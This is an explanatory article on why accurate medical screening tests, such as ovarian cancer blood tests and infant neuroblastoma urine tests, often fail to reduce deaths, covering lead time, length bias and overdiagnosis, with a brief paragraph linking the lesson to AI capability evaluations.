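# Screening Tests That Detect Disease Without Improving Outcomes, and the Lesson for AI Evaluations

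## What a screening test is supposed to achieve

Between 2001 and 2011, doctors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland offered about 50,000 women a yearly test for ovarian cancer. The test caught about 84% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of testing and correctly cleared 99.8% of the women who did not have the disease. *Mortality impact, risks, and benefits of general population screening for ovarian cancer*, by Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, found no significant reduction in deaths among these women some 16 years after they joined, compared with an unscreened group.

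Several medical tests detect disease accurately, yet the people who take them live no longer and no better than people who do not. Doctors and patients have often taken evidence that a test is accurate as evidence that it helps, but the two claims need separate proof.

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find a disease earlier than it would otherwise be found. Nearly everyone screened is free of the disease, so false alarms and needless operations fall mostly on people who had nothing to gain. The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* therefore list a suitably accurate test and better outcomes from early intervention as separate requirements. Monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring a patient already under care to guide treatment, must also make someone better off. Examples include midwives following a baby's heart rate through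 labour and intensive-care doctors following the pressure in the artery that leads to the lungs.

### Accuracy in numbers

Accuracy is how well a test's results match the true state of the people tested. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The ovarian trial, known as UKCTOCS (the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening), gives a worked example. Its blood-test strategy, scaled to 10,000 women who each go through one yearly round, produces roughly these numbers:

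| | Ovarian or tubal cancer within a year | No such cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (went on to surgery) | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Cleared | 1 | 9,978 | 9,979 |
| Total | 7 | 9,993 | 10,000 |

The strategy flagged 6 of the 7 women with cancer and cleared 9,978 of the 9,993 without it. But only 6 of the 21 women who had surgery had ovarian or tubal cancer. The unrounded counts give a sensitivity of 83.8% (212 of 253) and a positive predictive value of 28.8%.

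A very specific test can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the disease is rare. If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

In UKCTOCS, *p* was about 7 in 10,000. If one woman in a hundred had had the cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a predictive value of about 85%. Because the cancer is so rare, small differences in specificity also matter a great deal. UKCTOCS tested yearly ultrasound scans in another 50,000 women, with a specificity of 99.5%, compared with 99.8% for the blood-test strategy. Ultrasound had a predictive value of 9.1% and led to surgery on about 50 women without ovarian cancer per 10,000 screens, compared with 15 for the blood-test strategy.

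### How researchers measure accuracy

*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* describes the usual design, in which researchers recruit a consecutive series of patients with a suspected disease and give each patient both the new test and the best existing method of establishing who has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of what such studies should report, calls the new test the index test and the best existing method the reference standard. The people who read one result should not know the other. The researchers then sort the patients into a table like the one above and calculate the percentages.

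The design is simple and fairly cheap, but the percentages may not hold in a clinic if the researchers use only healthy people as the comparison group or leave some of the tested patients out of the analysis. Bossuyt and colleagues also stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how researchers define the reference standard.

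Surgeons can't operate on 50,000 apparently healthy women to check which of them have cancer, so UKCTOCS used surgery as the reference standard for the women it flagged and a year of follow-up for the rest. The length of follow-up affects the measured sensitivity. *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers* reports that, in the rounds after the first, the blood-test strategy's sensitivity for invasive cancers was 85.8% with one year of follow-up and 74.4% with two.

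The percentages also describe a long sequence of steps that began with a blood test. A computer program read the trend in each woman's CA125, a protein that often rises with ovarian cancer. According to *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, the trial's 2016 mortality report, the investigators set the cut-offs so that each year about 15% of women fell into an intermediate-risk group, who had another blood test, and 2% into a higher-risk group, who had another blood test and a scan. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) counted a woman as positive only if she had surgery or a biopsy after a clinician had assessed her. About 0.2% did in any one round, so the 99.8% specificity describes the whole sequence, not the first blood test.

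Even a flawless accuracy study measures only whether test results and disease agree at one point in time or, for screening, over a short window. Because everyone in the study takes the test, it cannot show what would have happened to them without it.

### Clinical utility

Clinical utility is the net improvement in people's outcomes from using a test, compared with not using it. *Beyond Diagnostic Accuracy* compares the test with the best current alternative, which may be another test or no test at all. The glossary in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) has a looser definition, which also includes providing useful information about diagnosis or treatment. A test that informed doctors without changing patients' outcomes would meet that definition, so the stricter one is better for screening.

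A test result can improve a patient's health only if it changes a decision, the decision changes treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome. This sequence is called the test-treatment chain, and it can fail at any step. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for developers of bedside tests, adds that results may arrive too slowly in a real hospital or may not influence what doctors do. Sometimes doctors are right not to change their plans, because the result leaves the probability of disease on the same side of the action threshold, the level above which acting is better than not acting.

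To have a net benefit, screening must also do more good than harm. In the blood-test group of UKCTOCS, some women had surgery that found only benign growths or normal ovaries and tubes, and about 3% of them suffered a complication.

Proof that a test changes what doctors do is weak evidence that it helps patients. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which a test's effects on further tests and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients. A new test can also help patients without being more accurate. *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that it may help because it is less invasive, because more people can have it, or because it allows urgent treatment to start sooner.

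### Counting deaths, and counting something else

Cancer screening aims mainly to prevent deaths from the cancer. Disease-specific mortality is the number of deaths from the disease divided by the number of people in the group, diagnosed or not. In the unscreened group of UKCTOCS, 619 of 101,314 women died of ovarian or tubal cancer, or 0.6%. Dividing the same deaths by the 1,016 women with a diagnosis gives 61%, but this second figure can mislead because screening changes who is diagnosed and when. Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis can all improve statistics that start from the diagnosis without changing the number of deaths.

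Measuring disease-specific mortality requires someone to decide what each person died of, and knowing who was screened might influence that decision. UKCTOCS gave the medical notes to a committee of pathologists and oncologists after removing any mention of the woman's trial group. All-cause mortality counts deaths from anything, so it avoids this judgement and includes deaths caused by the screening or treatment. However, one disease usually accounts for only a small part of the total. Suppose that 10% of the people in a trial die, including 0.6% who die of the disease in question. A programme that prevented a fifth of those disease deaths would lower the total from 10% to 9.88%, and only a very large trial could distinguish that from chance.

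The size of a benefit also depends on how one expresses it. In the 2016 report, 0.34% of the unscreened women and 0.29% of the women in the blood-test group had died of ovarian cancer. The relative reduction is the difference as a share of the unscreened group's risk, here about 15%. The absolute reduction is the plain difference, 0.05 percentage points, or 5 women in 10,000. Both figures describe the same deaths, and a reader who sees only the relative one will probably imagine something much larger. (Chance could explain this particular gap: the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 3% increase to a 30% reduction.)

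Deaths take many years to accumulate, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, which can be measured sooner and stands in for the outcome that matters. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by their evidence, from candidates still under evaluation to validated surrogates. A surrogate is validated when clinical data give strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

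In cancer screening, the usual surrogate is the stage of the cancer at diagnosis, meaning how far it has spread. Stage is an attractive surrogate because more than 90% of women with stage I ovarian cancer survive five years, compared with 13% of women with stage IV. But these are different women with different tumours, so the percentages do not show that diagnosing a woman at stage I instead of stage IV would improve her chance of survival to the same degree. The UKCTOCS blood-test strategy found more cancers at an early stage but did not significantly reduce deaths, and Menon and colleagues warn researchers to be cautious about using early stage as a surrogate.

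### The randomised screening trial

People who come forward for screening differ from people who stay away, often in ways that affect how long they live. There was a trace of this even among the unscreened women in UKCTOCS, who had all volunteered for the trial. Menon and colleagues report that 77% of those who developed ovarian or tubal cancer were alive a year after diagnosis, compared with a national figure of 68%, adjusted for age and period. A simple comparison of screened and unscreened people would mix these differences with any effect of the test.

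Randomisation deals with the problem by letting chance decide who is offered screening. In UKCTOCS, a computer assigned each woman to yearly blood tests, yearly ultrasound or no screening, in the ratio 1:1:2. With more than 200,000 women, the groups were closely matched on age, weight and medical history, and probably on things nobody measured too. If deaths later differ between the groups by more than chance would produce, the difference reflects the offer of screening.

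Researchers must count each woman in the group she was assigned to, even if she skips every screening appointment or, in the unscreened group, arranges a scan elsewhere. This is called analysis by intention to screen. Women who skip appointments may be sicker or healthier than the rest, so dropping them could bring back the differences that randomisation removed. Keeping them somewhat dilutes the measured effect. Women in the blood-test group attended about 81% of their yearly screens, and about 4% of the unscreened women who answered a follow-up questionnaire had ovarian screening outside the trial. The result measures the effect of a health service offering screening, which may be smaller than the test's effect for someone who attended every round.

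A trial of this kind tests the whole screening process, from blood sample to surgery, so it can show that a programme failed without showing which step was at fault. Its findings also apply to a particular period. Menon and colleagues limit theirs to the strategies they tested, combined with the treatments of 2001–11. Even so, under the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria*, randomised trials remain the expected standard wherever they are feasible.

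The same screening test can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because each involves a different comparison. An accuracy study compares test results with whether the same people have the disease. A study of stage compares how advanced tumours are at diagnosis, and a mortality trial compares deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it. A mortality trial might also find fewer deaths from the disease but no change in total deaths, either because it was too small to detect a change or because deaths from other harms offset the gain.

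The word "accurate" only loosely describes the tests that raise this problem. The UKCTOCS blood-test strategy was highly specific. Electronic monitoring of a baby's heart in labour raises many false alarms, and a catheter in the pulmonary artery measures pressure precisely but does not provide a diagnosis. Fewer false alarms might make a noisy test useful. In UKCTOCS, they would have spared some women an operation but would not have lowered the number of deaths from ovarian cancer.

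AI developers also run tests, called capability evaluations, to find out whether a system can do a specified task. Safety-related evaluations cover tasks relevant to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to judge whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

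## Why better survival can appear when no life is saved

Five-year survival is the share of people diagnosed with a disease who are still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening would raise this figure even if early treatment did nothing, so a higher figure doesn't show that screening saves lives. Many people take it as proof anyway, because in most cancers five-year survival is much higher when doctors find the tumour early. *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2025) describes a video in which two commentators, Nassim Taleb and Emi Gal, make this mistake while discussing full-body MRI scans for people without symptoms. They conclude that screening for these cancers is beneficial because a table shows much higher survival for patients with localised tumours than for patients whose cancer has spread.

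### Lead time

Suppose 100 people have the same cancer and will all die of it at 70. Without screening, they go to a doctor with symptoms at 67 and live for three more years, so their five-year survival is 0%. If screening instead finds all 100 cancers at 60, and treatment makes no difference, they live for ten years after diagnosis. Their five-year survival is then 100%, but they still all die at 70. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) uses these ages to explain lead time, the time by which screening advances the diagnosis. The lead time here is seven years, but a little over two would have been enough to raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%.

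Any screening test that works must produce some lead time, because a test that never led to an earlier diagnosis couldn't help anyone. Researchers can't subtract the lead time from an individual patient's survival time, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out when it would have caused symptoms.

### Length bias

Screening is more likely to find slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones because they stay detectable for longer before causing symptoms. Suppose that 100 fast tumours and 100 slow tumours become detectable every year, and that a fast tumour stays detectable for one year before it causes symptoms and a slow one for five. On any given day there are about 100 fast tumours and 500 slow ones to find, so a single round of screening finds about one fast tumour for every five slow ones, although both kinds arise equally often.

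Suppose also that early treatment changes nothing, and that 20% of people with fast tumours and 80% of people with slow ones live at least five years. To exclude lead time, we count from the day symptoms would have begun. Without screening, five-year survival is 50%. Among the 600 people whose tumours the screen found, it is 70%.

Regular screening makes the contrast greater. A perfect test given every two years would catch all the slow tumours but only half of the fast ones, because the other half would appear and cause symptoms between screens. Survival would be 60% among people diagnosed by screening and 20% among people diagnosed from symptoms. A hospital that compared these two groups would find a threefold difference in survival, but survival among all patients would still be 50%.

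### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. It includes detecting cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms, cancers that stop growing or shrink, and cancers that would eventually have caused symptoms if the person had not died of something else first.

Wegwarth and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 people have progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive five years after diagnosis, so the five-year survival rate is 40%. Screening then finds another 2,000 people with cancers that would never have progressed. All of them are alive after five years, so the survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), but the number of deaths is still 600.

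An overdiagnosed cancer is real but harmless, so it is not a false positive. In UKCTOCS, most of the women who had surgery after the blood-test strategy had a false positive result, and the surgery revealed the mistake. When a cancer is overdiagnosed, the pathologist correctly confirms that the tumour is cancer. The patient is treated, does well, and has every reason to believe that the test saved their life. An accuracy study would count the case as a true positive, so a test that found more harmless cancers could have a higher positive predictive value than one that did not detect them.

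### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to compare groups. The most direct method is to count the cancers in a screened group and a similar unscreened group. The screened group has more diagnosed cancers at first, partly because screening finds some of them earlier. After screening stops, the unscreened group should catch up as its tumours begin to cause symptoms. Suppose the screened group has 120 cancers and the unscreened group 100 when screening ends, and many years later the totals are 150 and 140. Then 10 of the 20 extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

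Researchers who stop counting too soon will mistake early diagnosis for overdiagnosis. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, measured the size of this error with a simulation. They modelled women aged 50 to 79 with roughly the breast cancer rates of England and Wales before screening began there, and screened everyone aged 50 to 69 every two years for 20 years. Screening advanced the diagnosis by an average of 40 months, and there was no overdiagnosis at all. The simulation still produced a large excess of cancers:

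| Years since screening began | Excess cancers, ages 50–69 | Excess cancers, ages 50–79 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102% | 62% |
| 10 | 51% | 25% |
| 20 (screening stops) | 37% | 14% |
| 25 | 20% | 3% |
| 30 | 15% | 1% |

In Duffy and Parmar's simulation, the excess of diagnoses disappeared only when they followed the women for 30 years and included those up to ten years past the screening age. A Norwegian study had found an 18% excess after about ten years. With 77% of women attending screening, the simulation would produce a 19% excess from lead time alone, so the Norwegian figure might include no overdiagnosis.

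The alternative is to model lead time and estimate how often it would exceed the patient's remaining lifetime. Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026), in *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, did this for breast screening in Slovenia, which started in one region in 2008 and reached the whole country by 2019. Because the programme expanded gradually, they could compare women who had been invited with women who had not. They estimated that 33% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed (95% confidence interval 25% to 43%). About 30% would never have progressed, and the other 3% would have progressed too slowly to matter before the woman died of something else. Counting the excess cancers gave a similar figure, 36%.

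Lead-time estimates depend heavily on the model. When Vratanar and Pohar Perme assumed that every cancer would eventually cause symptoms, they estimated an average lead time of 3.8 years. When they allowed for some harmless cancers, the model fitted the data better and the average for the remaining cancers fell to 1.8 years. The 40 months (about 3.3 years) in Duffy and Parmar's simulation is closer to the longer estimate. If the shorter estimate is nearer the truth, the excess caused by early diagnosis would fade sooner than in the table, and more of any remaining excess would be due to overdiagnosis.

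Italian researchers reached a much lower estimate of overdiagnosis than the Slovenian one. In *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography*, they found 36.2% more cancers than expected among women aged 50 to 74, but only 4.6% more after correcting for lead time. They had just five years of data, so their estimate depended almost entirely on that correction.

The rate of overdiagnosis also depends on the denominator. In Slovenia, screening found 2,894 of the 4,285 breast cancers among the invited women. If 33% of the screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, that is about 22% of all the cancers in the group, and a far smaller share of the women invited. *Screening for lung cancer* (Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives both kinds of figure for CT scans of people at high risk of lung cancer. Its estimate, from three trials with at least six years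 of follow-up after screening ended, is 222 overdiagnosed cancers per 100,000 people screened, or 7% of the cancers detected. Overdiagnosis sounds negligible in the first figure but not in the second. Neither figure is precise, since the confidence interval for the 7% runs from below zero to 24%.

### Rising incidence and flat mortality

Thyroid cancer in South Korea is probably the best-known case of nationwide overdiagnosis. The national cancer screening programme that the government began in 1999 did not include the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. In 2014, Ahn, Kim and Welch calculated that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed the same (*South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, The ASCO Post).

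*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the medical records of 5,796 patients sampled from the national cancer registry. The rate of new thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the rise, while cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body barely increased. Screening found 15% of the sampled cancers in 1999 and 56% in 2008.

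Treatment after these diagnoses harmed many patients. About two-thirds had their whole thyroid removed and needed replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism (damage to the small glands that control calcium in the blood) and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Park and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that overdiagnosis explains the whole rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses, partly because large tumours had also become more common in the United States. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* reviews other possible causes, including obesity and environmental exposure, but notes that randomised trials have not confirmed that thyroid screening works. A real epidemic would also leave the death rate flat if screening prevented as many deaths as the epidemic added each year, but that is hard to believe with a 15-fold rise.

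Comparisons within the country suggest the same. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) used a survey of 226,873 people to compare the country's 16 regions. Regions with more thyroid screening tended to have more thyroid cancer diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The correlation between screening and thyroid cancer deaths was −0.08, but its confidence interval ran from −0.59 to 0.63, so the regional data on deaths are weak evidence by themselves.

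The period after the publicity is a good test of how to read these statistics. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, report that incidence fell from 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. (They adjusted for age differently from Park and colleagues, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.) Among patients, thyroid cancer deaths rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors may now be missing dangerous cancers.

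Some of this rise would have occurred even if doctors had only stopped diagnosing harmless tumours. Removing patients who were never going to die of the disease raises the death rate among those who remain, just as adding them lowers it. Cutting incidence from 91.9 to 50.6 in this way would multiply the death rate among patients by about 1.8. It actually rose by a factor of about 3.6, so something else must have contributed. The cause may be the shorter follow-up of recent patients, since deaths from very advanced cancers come early, or the missed cancers that concern Kim and colleagues. However, according to earlier studies they cite, thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population continued to decline after diagnoses fell.

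The same process affected survival and stage in lung cancer among women in Taiwan. Fewer than 5% of women there smoke, but hospitals began promoting low-dose CT scans to them in the mid-2000s. In *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022) compared the national figures for 2004 and 2018. Early-stage cancers rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 women, but late-stage cancers did not fall, going from 18.7 to 19.3. The additional early-stage diagnoses lowered the late-stage share from 89% to 57%. A doctor who saw only these percentages would think that screening was catching cancers before they spread.

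Five-year survival rose from 18% for women diagnosed in 2004 to 40% for women diagnosed in 2013, arguably the highest rate in the world. But lung cancer deaths fell only from 17 to 16 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2018. Gao and colleagues show how few extra diagnoses are needed to raise survival this much. If 20 of 100 patients survive for five years and screening adds 25 harmless cancers, 45 of 125 patients survive, or 36%. Incidence actually rose by 28% up to 2013.

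Gao and colleagues had no record of which women had been scanned, and they accept that screening may have helped a few. Lead time seems unlikely to explain why late-stage cancers did not fall, because CT finds lung cancer about two years earlier on average and they had 14 years of data. They estimate that between 7,000 and 12,000 women were overdiagnosed.

### Fifty years of survival figures

Welch and colleagues (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, compared changes in five-year survival and mortality for the 20 most common types of solid tumour in the US between 1950 and 1995. Survival improved for all 20, by 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer and up to 50 for prostate cancer, while mortality fell for 12 and rose for the other 8. Cancers with larger gains in survival did not tend to have larger falls in mortality, as the correlation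 between the two changes was 0.00. Survival tended to rise more for cancers whose incidence had risen more, with a correlation of 0.49, which suggests that much of the improvement came from changes in diagnosis.

Lichtenberg replied that Welch and colleagues did not control for changes in incidence. Mortality depends on both how many people get a cancer and how many survive it. When Lichtenberg held incidence growth constant in US and Australian data, he found a highly significant correlation between changes in survival and changes in mortality.

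The objection is fair. Suppose a cancer used to affect 100 people a year and kill 50 of them within five years, and now affects 200 and still kills 50. Five-year survival has risen from 50% to 75%, but the number of deaths hasn't changed. If the cancer has really become twice as common, better treatment is saving 50 more people a year. If the 100 extra patients instead have harmless tumours that only a scan could find, treatment is saving no more people than before. The figures are the same in both cases, so a correlation of zero doesn't show that cancer treatment failed to improve after 1950, and controlling for incidence doesn't show that screening helped. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know why incidence rose.

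### How doctors read the figures

Wegwarth and colleagues tested whether US primary care physicians understood these problems. In an internet survey in 2010 and 2011, they described two imaginary screening tests to 412 physicians, reversing the order for half of them. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other lowered cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Both sets of numbers came from prostate cancer, but they called the diseases X and Z so that the physicians' existing opinions would not affect their answers.

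The survival figures were much more persuasive:

| Physicians' response | Survival 68% → 99% | Deaths 2 → 1.6 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Would definitely recommend the test | 69% | 23% |
| Would definitely or probably recommend it | 95% | 70% |
| Said that it saves lives | 82% | 60% |
| Called the benefit large or very large (of those who said it saves lives) | 83% | 28% |

Nearly half of the physicians who thought the first test saved lives estimated that it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths per 1,000 people screened. They had apparently subtracted 68% from 99%. The trial behind the second set of figures found about 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 over five years.

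The physicians may have been right to be cautious about the second test. Preventing 4 deaths among 10,000 people is a small benefit, and a careful doctor might want to know about the harms, which the survey left out, before definitely recommending the test. Their answers to direct questions are harder to defend. When Wegwarth and colleagues asked what proves that a screening test saves lives, 76% of the physicians accepted better five-year survival among people diagnosed by screening, almost as many as the 81% who accepted lower mortality in a randomised trial. Finding more cancers through screening was enough proof for 47% of them.

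Extra information often made physicians' judgments worse. After reading that the second test also raised the number of diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000, 62% became more likely to recommend it. That increase amounts to about 47 additional diagnoses for each death prevented, and overdiagnosis is the most plausible explanation for them. When a short note explained that better survival does not prove a benefit, 21% became less likely to recommend the first test, but 29% became more likely to. The survey measured reactions to hypothetical tests, so it can't show how these physicians advised real patients.

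### When survival is a fair measure

Wegwarth and colleagues think many of the physicians read the survival rates as if they came from a treatment trial, where that reading would have been correct. Welch and colleagues also accept five-year survival as a valid way to compare cancer treatments within a randomised trial. Everyone in such a trial already has a diagnosis when they are randomly assigned a treatment. The two groups therefore contain a similar mix of fast, slow and harmless tumours, and researchers measure survival from the same point for both. If 10% of the patients in one group die within a year, 90% have survived, so either figure gives a doctor the same information.

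Screening happens before diagnosis, so it affects both who is diagnosed and when survival time begins. Randomisation alone does not solve this. If researchers randomly assigned people to screening but compared survival from diagnosis only among those who developed cancer, all three biases would remain. To avoid them, researchers must measure survival from the day of randomisation and include everyone, with or without cancer. In the unscreened group of UKCTOCS, 99.4% of the women did not die of ovarian or tubal cancer. Even a successful screening programme would usually raise survival measured this way by less than one percentage point.

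## Comparing screened and unscreened populations: urine tests for infant neuroblastoma

For almost twenty years Japan tested most of its babies for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, largely because nearly all the babies whose tumours the test found survived. Nobody ran a randomised trial of the test. The programme ended because of evidence that compared deaths in populations of children who were offered the test with deaths in populations who were not.

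### The tumour and the test

Neuroblastoma grows from immature nerve cells in various parts of the body. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 40% of cases appear in the first year of life and more than 90% by age six.

Most of these tumours produce catecholamines, chemical messengers such as norepinephrine and dopamine. The body breaks norepinephrine down into vanillylmandelic acid (VMA) and dopamine into homovanillic acid (HVA). Both end up in the urine, so a laboratory can measure them in a sample blotted from a wet nappy. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, an evidence summary for doctors, reports that 75% to 90% of neuroblastomas release these substances. Screening programmes had a lower sensitivity, between 40% and 80%.

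Early detection looked promising because infants with neuroblastoma do much better than older children. Woods puts the cure rate at about 90% for children whose tumours appear before 18 months, while Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* gives a five-year survival of around 55% for children diagnosed between one and four. Doctors hoped that finding tumours in infancy would give more children the infants' better chance of survival. This could work only if older children's tumours were the same kind as infants' and had gone undetected.

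### Japan's programme

Screening began in Kyoto in 1973. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, recounts that survival among the city's neuroblastoma patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. An interim report from eight districts, *Mass screening for neuroblastoma in infants in Japan* (Sawada, Nakata and colleagues, 1984), was just as encouraging. Tests of 281,939 six-month-olds had found 16 tumours, and 15 of the 16 children were alive.

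The government extended the test nationwide in the mid-1980s, and around 90% of parents accepted it. Of the roughly 337 infants diagnosed in the first three years, 97% were alive in 1990.

All these figures measure survival from diagnosis, so lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis could have produced them even if treatment had no effect. Health authorities in New South Wales, Australia, had planned their own screening programme because of the Japanese results. Testing Treatments describes how an Australian specialist re-analysed the data, measuring survival from birth instead of from diagnosis. The difference between screened and unscreened children disappeared, and New South Wales dropped the plan.

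Death rates would have been a better guide from the start, but neuroblastoma killed fewer than 100 children a year in all of Japan. Katanoda doubts that researchers could have detected a change in one city's death rate even if they had followed its residents for decades.

### The Quebec and German studies

Quebec already collected urine from three-week-old babies to look for inherited disorders, and more than 90% of families took part. Woods, who led the neuroblastoma study there, says his team did not randomise because the province felt it had to advertise the new test heavily to persuade the public, and some children assigned not to be screened would have been screened anyway. The researchers instead offered the test to every child in the province and used Ontario, Minnesota and other parts of North America as controls. About 476,600 children born between 1989 and 1994 were eligible for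 tests at three weeks and six months, and 92% took part, though only about three-quarters had the six-month test.

German researchers suspected that this was too early to catch the dangerous tumours, so they tested children at about one year. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports that they offered the test to 2,581,188 children in six of the 16 German states and used 2,117,600 children in the other states as controls. They tested 1,475,773 children, or 57.2% of those offered the test. The paper gives a participation rate of 61.2%, which is the share of the roughly 2.41 million children born between July 1994 and October 1999.

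Neither study found that screening reduced deaths:

| Per 100,000 children | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with neuroblastoma | 24.8, compared with 11.4 expected | 13.4 in the screening states, 9.3 in the control states (ages 1–6) |
| Advanced disease | 1.52 times the expected number in older children (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.23) | 3.7 stage 4 cases among screened children, 3.8 among controls |
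| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 4.8, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the control areas | 3.5 in the screening states, 3.8 in the control states |
| Overdiagnosed | At most about 9 | About 7 of those screened (4.6 to 9.2) |

Stage 4 means the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. If screening had caught such tumours early, fewer children should have reached stage 4.

The overdiagnosis figure for Quebec is an upper limit calculated from the case counts. Doctors there diagnosed 118 children where 54.5 would have been normal, an excess of about 63. But Van Hoff (1997), in *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?*, notes that the urine tests found only 43 of the tumours. Another 20 were found before the first test, possibly because the publicity had made parents and doctors more alert. Even if all 43 tumours were harmless, the overdiagnosis rate would be 9 per 100,000 children. In Germany,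 screening found 149 tumours, or about 10 per 100,000 children tested. An estimate of 7 overdiagnosed per 100,000 therefore means that roughly two-thirds of the children whose tumours it found gained nothing from the diagnosis.

Schilling and colleagues compared children who took the test with all children in the control states, so differences between families who accept screening and those who don't could have affected the result. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results, about 20 years after screening ended, and counts all children in the screening states, whether or not they took the test. Incidence was 15.7 per 100,000 among participants and 13.4 overall, which implies about 9.8 among children who skipped the test. That is close to the 9.3 in the control states, so the two parts of Germany probably had similar underlying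 rates of the disease. All the extra cases were at stages 1 to 3. Deaths within ten years of diagnosis did not differ significantly between the screening and control states, or between children born during the study and those born before or after it.

The Quebec and German papers appeared together in 2002. In May 2003 Japan's health ministry convened a committee to reconsider its programme, and three months later the committee recommended stopping it. Routine testing of six-month-olds ended in the fiscal year that ran to March 2004.

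### Harmless tumours and lethal ones

Van Hoff describes two kinds of neuroblastoma. Most tumours diagnosed before a child's first birthday have extra chromosomes and a good outlook. Surgery alone often cures them, and some regress, meaning they shrink and vanish without treatment. The other kind causes almost all the deaths. It usually appears after the first birthday, when it has already spread, and often carries many extra copies of the *MYCN* gene.

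Screening found the first kind and mostly missed the second. In Quebec, 52 of the 55 children diagnosed after the first test had had normal results. In Germany, 3 of the 149 children diagnosed through screening had died by 2002, compared with 14 of the 55 who fell ill after a negative test. *10 years neuroblastoma screening in Europe* describes another 16 children who developed the disease after a normal test, typically about two years later. Eleven of them already had stage 4 disease.

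Van Hoff concluded that the aggressive tumours arise anew rather than from tumours that a test could have found earlier. Woods, who is less definite, suggests that they may not release enough catecholamines, may grow too fast between tests to be caught, or may resist treatment even when small. They might also begin early and stay undetectable for a long time. GPOH's *Trial literature on neuroblastoma*, a list of research from the German society for childhood cancer, includes a 2023 paper by Körber and colleagues whose title states that neuroblastoma arises in early fetal development. Under any of these explanations, a normal result at six months offers little reassurance.

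Austrian researchers tried screening later, between seven and twelve months of age. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening in Late Infancy*, by Kerbl, Urban and colleagues, compared 313,860 screened infants with 572,483 who did not take part. The National Cancer Institute gives an incidence of 18.2 per 100,000 in the screened group and 11.2 in the other, with death rates of 0.96 and 1.57 per 100,000. These rates amount to about 3 deaths in the screened group and 9 in the other, and the difference in death rates was not statistically significant.

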